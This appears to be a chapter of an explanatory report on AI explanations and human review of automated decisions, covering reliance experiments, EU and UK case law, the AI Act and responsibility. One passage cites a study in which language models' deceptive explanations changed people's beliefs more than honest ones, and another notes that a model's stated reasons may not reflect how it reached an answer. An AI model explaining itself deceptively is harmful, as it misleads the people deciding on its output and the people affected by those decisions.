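The original hope was that reviewers would reject an algorithm's advice when the explanation revealed bad reasoning. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports that experiments had generally not confirmed this. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) found a more mixed record. In some studies people did better with explanations, but it was unclear whether the explanations had improved their judgment or just convinced them to trust the AI. Many other studies found that explanations made people worse at deciding when to rely on the AI. Still others found that people with explanations could sometimes outperform both the AI and people working alone.

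Spotting an AI's bad reasoning may not help people correct its mistakes. In the University of Texas study, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants predicted occupations from short biographies, with an AI's recommendation and an explanation of which features it relied on. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary by the university's McCombs business school, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. The AI's reliance on gender was a reason to object to the model, but it didn't show that an individual answer was wrong. A model that relies on the word "she" may still correctly identify a nurse, and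 one that relies only on job-related words may be wrong.

Reviewers may also pay more attention to whether they agree with the advice than to the reasons for it. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. This could help officers with sound intuition resist bad advice, but it would also make it hard to correct a prejudiced officer with fair recommendations, even if they were explained.

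Explanations might work better if they show what would have changed a recommendation (counterfactuals) than if they show how important each factor was. Kuhl and Bush (2025), in *When Bias Backfires*, cite a clinical study in which people over-relied on AI 21% less with counterfactuals than with factor importance. In their own experiment, 294 participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times. They made the first 20 choices alone, the next 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, and the last 20 alone again. When the candidates were a man and a woman, the assistant always recommended the man to some participants and always recommended the woman to the others. About half the participants also saw a counterfactual, for example that the assistant would have recommended candidate B if B's education had been better.

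These counterfactuals were false because the assistant chose by gender, so a better education would not have changed its choice. Participants followed the assistant about 70% of the time when the candidates were similarly qualified, and the explanations did not significantly change how often they followed it or how much they trusted it. Only eight of the 294 participants noticed any systematic bias.

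The explanations did seem to affect participants' later choices. When participants chose alone again, those who had seen no explanations leaned towards the gender the assistant had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned towards the other gender. Kuhl and Bush suggest that the explanations may have provoked a reaction against the assistant's preferences. The experiment had only 130 participants in four groups, and the researchers had predicted the opposite for those with explanations, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Even if it holds up, this shift is a poor form of oversight, because the biased recommendations had already taken effect and participants had replaced one bias with another.

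### Why explanations can increase reliance on right and wrong advice alike

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors only if it tends to look different when the algorithm is wrong. The claimant's 62 points would come with the same list of factors whether she had moved twice to escape a violent partner or to hide a second income. If every flag comes with a sensible-looking list, officials may simply agree with more flags.

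Suppose officials who review claims without explanations stop 60% of the fraudulent ones and 20% of the honest ones, and explanations raise both figures by ten percentage points.

| Flagged claims | Errors without explanations | Errors with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 fraudulent, 350 honest | 60 frauds paid + 70 honest claims stopped = 130 | 45 + 105 = 150 |
| 350 fraudulent, 150 honest | 140 + 30 = 170 | 105 + 45 = 150 |

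The officials are no better at telling fraud from honesty in the second row than in the first. Explanations add 20 errors in the first row because most flags are wrong, and remove 20 in the second because most are right. In an experiment with a fairly accurate AI, explanations can therefore improve decisions just by making people agree with the AI more often.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Explanations improved the overall results, but the researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

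Language models can produce explanations in fluent prose, which might be easier to follow than a list of weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 320 people, who judged either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

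Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. GPT-4o, which wrote the explanations, is now an old model, but the researchers compared its explanations with newer models' and did not expect substantially different results.

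### When an explanation makes an answer cheaper to check

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on ai systems during decision-making* argues that people choose whether to engage with an explanation, and disputes the idea that they inevitably trust AI too much. It found situations in which explanations did reduce over-reliance. If people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, an explanation should help most when it makes the answer easier to check. For example, an official learns very little from "two changes of address", but if the explanation adds that both were to 14 Mill Road, six days apart, the official can see almost immediately that the office may have recorded one move twice.

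*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this idea. In the first experiment, 27 people tried to work out the missing panel in difficult visual puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could change their minds at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. A second experiment, with 100 people, also found no significant benefit from adding explanations to the AI's answers.

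The third experiment used written logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Eighty people, divided into four groups, answered them.

| What participants saw | Questions answered correctly | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
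| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Participants who saw the AI's own explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which is what explanations are for. They were also the only group to beat the AI's 60%. A plausible reason is that these explanations were easier to check, because a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the question, while a verbal description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture.

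But this doesn't explain why the expert's explanations did so much worse, since a reader could presumably check those too. Participants rated the AI's explanations as clearer, which may have mattered more. Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues conclude only that the best kind of support depends on the task. Even the most successful group failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

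At the benefits office, an explanation could make it easy to check whether the recorded facts are true, especially if it links to the original documents. Even with the explanation, it would still be hard to check whether someone who did move twice is committing fraud.

A language model can also give reasons for its answer, but those reasons may not show how the model produced the answer. A reviewer who finds them convincing still needs to check the answer against other evidence.

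### What the EU's highest court required

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give a woman, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which could hardly explain the refusal. It argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to tell her more.

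An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had violated the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The ruling was final, but the City Council of Vienna refused to enforce it because it thought the company had done enough. The company had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court again, and a Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

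The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, sets several requirements for explaining a solely automated decision:

- The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.
- The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used.
- The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.
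- The complexity of the system is no excuse for not explaining it.
- An organisation that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The last requirement meant that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. The Court reasoned that people have a right to an explanation so that they can express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

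An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value the company gave her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. This is close to an explanation by weights. The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Most people would find this kind of explanation, a counterfactual, much easier to use than a formula.

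A counterfactual is also harder for the recipient to verify. Kuhl and Bush showed participants false counterfactuals, and very few suspected anything. The Court forbids such explanations by requiring the company to explain the procedure "actually applied". It also held that the company would have to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and the one that led to the refusal. But CK can't see inside the company's system, so a regulator or court may have to check the explanation for her.

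CK won a final ruling in 2019, but in February 2025 judges were still deciding what the company had to tell her. The national court in Vienna then had to apply their judgment to her case.

### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

The right that CK relied on applies to decisions that are solely automated, so the benefits office could argue that its human check means it owes no such explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is broader in this respect. It applies when an organisation takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice (wording reproduced in Springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). It covers most of the uses in Annex III, which lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, credit and public benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person,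 and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

If Article 86 covers the fraud tool, the claimant could ask both what the score contributed and what the official found. But Article 86 defines what the answer must contain less precisely than the Court's judgment does. An office might reply that the software flagged her claim and an official then stopped it because of concerns about her address. That reply would describe the AI's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but it would give her little to dispute.

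Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general start date, but its practical effect is uncertain. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, shows that the Omnibus left the general date unchanged. But the postponed rules include the one that classifies systems as high-risk. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, that rule will not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027.

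Until then, an organisation could argue that none of these systems legally counts as high-risk, so nobody can demand an explanation under Article 86. A claimant could reply that the legislators listed the sections to postpone and did not include Article 86. The wording of the start dates supports her argument, but the organisation's is also serious, because Article 86 depends on a classification that has not yet taken effect.

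### Explanations that support a challenge

The benefits office could write to the claimant that its advanced system had identified her claim as high-risk after analysing several indicators associated with fraud. Or it could write that its records show two changes of address, on 3 and 9 March, and that the software would not have flagged her claim if there had been only one. It would then explain that an official stopped the payment after the flag because she hadn't answered a letter sent to the second address, and tell her how to send evidence and who would consider it.

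The first letter may persuade her that the office knew what it was doing, but it gives her nothing to contest. With the second, she can show that she moved only once and never received the letter. An explanation helps someone challenge a decision if it is true, specific enough for them to check, and about something that could change the result.

Asking claimants whether a letter was clear and convincing would be a poor way to tell whether it informed them or only persuaded them. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. If more claimants accept the office's decisions after it rewrites its letters, some of them may be honest people who should have challenged those decisions.

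A better measure is how many mistaken decisions people get corrected. Suppose the office wrongly stops 70 claims in each of two months and sends a different letter each month. If seven claimants win their money back after the first letter and 35 after the second, the second letter works better, even if claimants like it less. The office would also need to check that the second letter hadn't helped more fraudsters win.

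Some people may challenge the rule rather than the facts. If CK learned that she would have got her contract with a different address, she could argue that where she lives is a bad reason to refuse her €10 a month of credit. A full list of weights may be more useful for such a challenge than a single counterfactual, because the company could choose a counterfactual about a less controversial factor.

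If the office worries that fraudsters will compare letters, it could leave out the points and the cut-off and still tell each claimant which records counted against her.

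## Who answers for a decision that a person has reviewed

An official at a benefits office reviews a flagged claim for ten minutes and stops the payment. If the decision is wrong, her involvement affects both the claimant's legal rights and who gets the blame.

Many governments want a person to review algorithmic decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world and sorts them by the kind of human involvement they call for.

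| What the policy requires | Documents | Of which laws or bills | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits or extra protections for "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 | The EU's GDPR |
| A person who has discretion | 14 | 1 | Canada's directive on automated decisions |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green ranks these approaches from least to most demanding, and 20 of the 23 laws and bills take the least demanding one. The counts describe his collection, not laws worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents on discretion are included because he searched specifically for material on controversial American risk assessment tools.

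The seven documents that call for meaningful input broadly agree that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. But none defines "meaningful" precisely enough to settle whether ten minutes with a file would qualify.

Green bases his argument about responsibility on the claim that reviewers mostly can't catch an algorithm's errors, although the evidence is more mixed than he suggests. If they can't, a rule that relies on them makes a flawed algorithm look safe, and an agency then adopts a tool it should have improved or abandoned. When the tool harms someone, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame the official who approved the result, although she didn't choose or design the tool, or decide how much time she had to review its results.

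He adds that human oversight policies would reduce the accountability of leaders and suppliers even if reviewers were good at their job. This claim is more important here, because better training wouldn't solve the problem. His example is the Austrian employment service, which used an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers got. The agency praised the algorithm's objectivity and precision, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that a person had to review. The agency could therefore take credit for the algorithm's successes while leaving its advisers responsible for the failures.

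Green supports this with examples but doesn't measure how often blame moves downwards. Blame doesn't have to move, since a court or an ombudsman can find fault with both an official and her director. The law strongly influences which of them has to answer.

### How a human check changes the claimant's rights

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. These special rules do not apply when a human is genuinely involved in the decision.

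| | Solely automated decision | Decision with genuine human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| May the organisation take it? | Only under one of the three exceptions | Yes, under the ordinary rules on personal data |
| Can the claimant demand that a person intervene, give her view and contest the decision? | Yes | Not under Article 22 |
| Can she demand information about the logic? | Yes | Disputed |

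An organisation can therefore reduce its duties by adding a human reviewer. Suppose the officials at the benefits office spent 20 seconds on each of the 500 flagged claims instead of ten minutes. The reviews would take them less than three hours a month instead of about 83. If 20 seconds were enough to make the decisions human ones, the office would avoid Article 22 with very little work, and claimants would lose rights in exchange for a check that did almost nothing for them.

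Green notes that any nominal human involvement satisfies the letter of such laws. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, makes the same complaint about companies, which he says can set up a review department instead of seriously considering the technology's risks. European data protection authorities tried to close this gap by issuing guidance that required more than "a token gesture". But guidance doesn't bind courts, and they settled little about the rule until 2023.

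### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in *Case C‑634/21* (2023) (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender in Germany had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

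If that were right, OQ would have had nobody to ask about the score. SCHUFA had calculated it but hadn't made the decision, and the lender that made the decision generally wouldn't know how the score was calculated.

The Court identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
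- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was profiling.
- **It must have legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a solely automated decision, and the agency that produces it has to comply with Article 22. The Court worried that companies could get around the rule if the score counted only as preparation. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

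The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that somebody else was responsible, so a bank employee's signature on the refusal no longer necessarily protects the agency. But it is still difficult to say how often people must follow an automated result before that result counts as the decision. If officials at the benefits office stop all 150 fraudulent claims and 70 of the honest ones among 500 flagged claims, they stop 220, or 44%. That is far from "almost all", so the office could plausibly argue that its officials make the decision to stop a payment. A claimant might reply that the flag is itself a decision if it delays her money for weeks. The Court's broad definition of a decision gives her an argument, though her case involves one organisation and the Court was dealing with a gap between two.

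The Court's test also doesn't measure the reviewer's competence. A careful loan officer might agree with an accurate score nearly every time, and the score could still have the "determining role" that the Court described. Some guidance goes further and treats frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, which gives organisations a reason to override the algorithm for show. Green objects to this approach because he thinks policymakers who distrust an algorithm enough to want people to override it regularly should improve it or stop using it.

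### Two reviewers who didn't count

Eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had detected suspicious activity using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond what the software reported.

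According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, the court treated three of the four decisions as solely automated. On paper, Uber had provided more review than most organisations do, but it hadn't shown how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted those three drivers or let them give their side. According to Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, the judges found that the reviews, which a lower court had accepted, were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

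Uber had to explain what its two reviewers had contributed; naming them and producing a protocol was not enough. If a court asked the benefits office for the same explanation, the office would want to show what the official had read, whom she had called and why she had reached her conclusion.

The fourth driver had a personal interview before Uber deactivated the account, and the court thought it plausible that a person had really intervened. This driver therefore had no Article 22 claim. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused the other three drivers' requests for information about automated decision-making, but it made no such finding for the fourth.

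Metikoš (2023) criticises the legal reasoning behind this result in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, an analysis of the three rulings. The court read the right to information about an algorithm's logic as covering only fully automated decisions. He argues that the wording also allows a broader reading. He notes that in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority ordered a company to provide such information even though the decision was not fully automated. People have an interest in understanding an algorithm that strongly influenced a decision, whoever made the final choice. Article 86 of the AI Act, discussed in the previous section, would partly fill this gap.

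The drivers won substantial disclosure about decisions that did count as solely automated. Metikoš reports that the court wanted the companies to disclose the main factors and their relative weights, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. The companies couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret. According to WageIndicator's summary (2023), the requests in the Ola case included information about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and the allocation of rides.

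Uber didn't comply fully. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the drivers were back in court in October 2023. Their union, ADCU, reported in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that a district court ordered the company to pay that sum for failing to explain its automated decisions to two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. This meets Bovens's definition of accountability, and the sanction fell on Uber, not on the two members of its risk team.

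The drivers' organisation behind the earlier case now argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. It makes this wider argument in *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim published by the Dutch judiciary. No court has yet ruled on the argument.

The Amsterdam and SCHUFA judgments make it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on an automated decision. They do less for someone whose reviewer genuinely considers the case but makes a mistake, perhaps influenced by the score, because the law treats that as a human decision.

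### The UK writes "meaningful" into law

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the new rules on automated decisions as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The rules apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. An organisation can now take most significant decisions by software alone if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

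Under this system, an organisation still benefits from claiming that a person was involved, because the safeguards then don't apply. But it benefits less than under the EU rule, because it could often have automated the decision lawfully anyway.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it expects of reviewers in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

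- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants a person to review every decision about an individual before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks remain automated. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as review. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did, which Uber lacked.

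By these standards, the benefits office's review of flagged claims might qualify, provided its officials have enough training and freedom. Paying the 9,500 claims without checking them probably doesn't, since the ICO says that approving a benefit has a legal effect, just as refusing one does. Someone who receives less than she should might complain, though few others will.

The criteria are clearer than anything in the documents Green surveyed, but they could still change. The ICO (2026) published them for consultation, and the Act lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to make the test stricter or to accept a quick look as enough.

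The same Act already sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. On a literal reading, an override button would be enough to stop a decision from counting as entirely automated, even if nobody ever pressed it.

Practice may fall short of the general rule. In *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO reported what more than 30 employers told it between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably taking solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers volunteered to talk and the ICO did not audit them, so the findings don't show how common the problem is across the economy. A separate ICO impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful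 human involvement inconsistently.

### What the AI Act asks of the organisation

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems regardless of whether a human was involved in a particular decision, which is the question lawyers argue about under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Act also sets out what the companies and public bodies responsible for a system must do to make that oversight work.

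Article 14 deals mainly with design. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

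Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. If the benefits office gave 500 claims to an untrained new employee whose manager discouraged overrides, the office would be at fault even though it had put a human in the process.

This partly answers Green. The duties fall on the provider and the deployer, so a regulator investigating a wrong decision could ask why the office's director had given the official so little time, and not only why the official had missed the mistake. But the rules assume that a well-trained, well-supported person can oversee the system effectively. Where that isn't true, an organisation could do everything Article 26 requires and still harm people.

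Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not yet apply to the systems that decide about people's benefits, jobs or credit, because the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Until then, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

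### Discretion as a justification in State v. Loomis

American courts have treated the human decision-maker as a reason to permit an algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The tool's owner kept its method secret, so Loomis couldn't check how it had produced the score. He argued that this violated his right to due process.

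The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. As Green recounts, the court knew of doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and required that judges receive a list of warnings with each score. Judges could use the score to inform certain parts of a sentence but not to determine it, and the court relied on their discretion to keep the tool within these limits. It also found that the sentencing judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without COMPAS. The Indiana Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in *Malenchik v. State* in 2010, when it left trial judges to decide how much weight risk assessments deserved.

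Green thinks the Wisconsin court's position contradicts itself. If a score may only support a sentence that the judge would have reached anyway, there is no point in using it. If the score is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, which raises the worries about accuracy and due process again. He also points to evidence that people often don't realise how much an algorithm has influenced them, so judges may be unable to limit a score's effect on their decisions.

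His dilemma is a little too simple. A judge may weigh ten considerations, none of which settles the sentence alone, and a risk score could change the outcome in a few close cases without determining most of them. But a defendant in one of those close cases would have to show that the score had made the difference, and the judge may honestly believe that it hadn't.

The judge's discretion did make some accountability possible, because he had to answer for the sentence. He had given his reasons in open court, and the higher court could examine whether they supported the sentence without the score. But once it was satisfied with them, nobody had to prove that Loomis's score was right, and the company that made COMPAS and the officials who had adopted it didn't have to answer for the tool.

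### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a more general difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government decision that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

The claimant in the previous section scored 62 points, and 60 were enough for a flag. Suppose she had moved once but the office had recorded the move twice.

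| Person | Contribution | What would have prevented the mistake | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Entered the move twice | Entering it once, for a score of 48 | The software accepted the duplicate |
| Supplier | Gave each move 14 points | Giving each move 12 points, for a score of 58 | The office approved the weights |
| Manager | Set the cut-off at 60 | Setting it at 63 | The director wanted 500 flags a month |
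| Director | Allowed ten minutes per claim | Allowing time for a phone call | The budget was fixed |
| Official | Stopped the payment | Noticing the duplicate, or calling anyway | She had ten minutes and followed the procedure |

Any of the five could have prevented the mistake, and each can name someone else who could have too. If the claimant has to prove that one person caused her loss, she may fail against all of them.

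Thompson preferred to judge each official by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, because that ignores what the person knew or could control. He also rejected holding everybody responsible as a group, because that tends to let individuals escape blame. By Thompson's standard, the clerk made a small careless slip. The director may deserve more blame if he knew that ten minutes left no time to call anyone, since his choice affected all 500 claimants.

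In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure and so protect the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the pilots, who had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions, lost control. Much of the blame went to them, although automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and the system had made it hard for them to understand what was happening.

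In the benefits case, the official who reviewed the decision is the obvious person to hold responsible. Her name is on the file, she made the final decision, and she is the person the claimant will have dealt with. Many other people contributed to the mistake, but their part in it is much harder to see.

Green describes a case from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the officers for not investigating properly. The police chief also blamed the officers, saying on television, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. His department had also chosen to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, despite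 evidence that the technology was less accurate on Black faces.

The officers were partly to blame. Arresting someone because of a match from a tool that is wrong 24 times out of 25 is terrible police work, and Green agrees that they could have been more thorough. An operator can be partly at fault and still be in a moral crumple zone if nobody else is blamed, because then nobody has to justify giving officers such a tool.

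A reviewer's lack of control can start well before she sees a case. Clyde gives the example of a content moderator at a social network. Software flags suspicious posts, then either deletes them immediately or sends them to the moderator. She ticks the boxes that match the company's policies, under pressure to work fast. She takes responsibility for a small set of choices within a process that others designed.

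In *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, Guillaud (2026) retells an experience the legal scholar Antonio Aloisi had at an airport. An airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than there were seats. Staff were there to help, but they could only give the two free seats to the first two people on the waiting list, whatever anyone's circumstances. Aloisi distinguishes two purposes of putting a person in such a process: making a human answerable and getting mistakes corrected. The airline's employees were easy to find and complain to, but they could not correct the mistake.

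He also suggests that regulators like human oversight because an auditor can easily check whether an organisation has appointed a reviewer. It is much harder to check whether the system discriminates, or whether the reviewer could do anything about it.

### Experiments on blame

Elish worked from case histories, which can't show how people would have divided the blame if the facts had been slightly different. Experiments can vary one fact at a time.

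Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public might therefore react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could be a mistake.

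Like the driver in the last case, an official who approves an algorithm's wrong advice has failed to correct a machine's error. The experiment suggests that people will give too little attention to the algorithm in such cases. But it also counts against a simple version of the crumple zone theory, since participants held the machine responsible when the human had done nothing wrong.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if the doctor had followed the advice. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice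 and giving standard care did not similarly protect the doctor.

If people judge officials in the same way, an official at the benefits office is safer when she does what both the software and the usual procedure suggest. This would add to the pressure on her to stop flagged claims she thinks are honest.

Neither experiment involved public officials, and participants judged short fictional stories. A court would hear evidence about training, time and instructions, and could reach a fairer conclusion. The studies are better evidence of how journalists, politicians and the public initially react, and these groups are often the first to decide whom an inquiry should examine.

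### What a named decision-maker adds

There is still a good argument for having a person sign the decision. A claimant can ask the official why she stopped the payment and tell her what she has missed. A tribunal can question her under oath, and her employer can discipline her. None of this is possible with software. If no one person made the decision, the claimant may meet only people who say that the computer made it.

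The legal part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because people can sue an organisation without naming a reviewer. Uber had to pay for decisions that the court considered automated, and OQ's case led to a ruling against SCHUFA's position without anyone identifying an employee who had scored her. Even when people know who made a decision, they may not be able to sue that person. The judge who sentenced Loomis was known, but American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so Loomis's remedy was an appeal.

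An official who reviews a decision can explain to a tribunal how she reached it, including whether she considered the claimant's letter and why she disbelieved the claimant. Software can produce a list of factors, but not this explanation. The official's account is valuable only if she contributed something of her own to the decision. If she approved the software's flag after 20 seconds, she can truthfully say only that the software had flagged the case.

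Her account is also more reliable if she wrote it down at the time. After a complaint, it is easy to invent a good reason for a decision, and an official with 30 cases a day may not remember the real one. The ICO's advice to keep a record of the human's involvement therefore helps claimants as well as regulators, provided the record gives her reasons and not just a ticked box.

The blame an official receives should also match what she could have changed. Suppose an ombudsman examines the 70 honest claims that officials wrongly stopped in one month. In 40 of them, the file contained a document that explained the suspicious facts. In the other 30, the mistake was in another department's records, which the officials couldn't open. It is fair to ask the officials about the 40, and perhaps to retrain or discipline someone who repeatedly ignored the documents. But the office could replace every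 official and still have the problem behind the other 30 the next month. Only somebody with authority over the records or the tool can answer for those.

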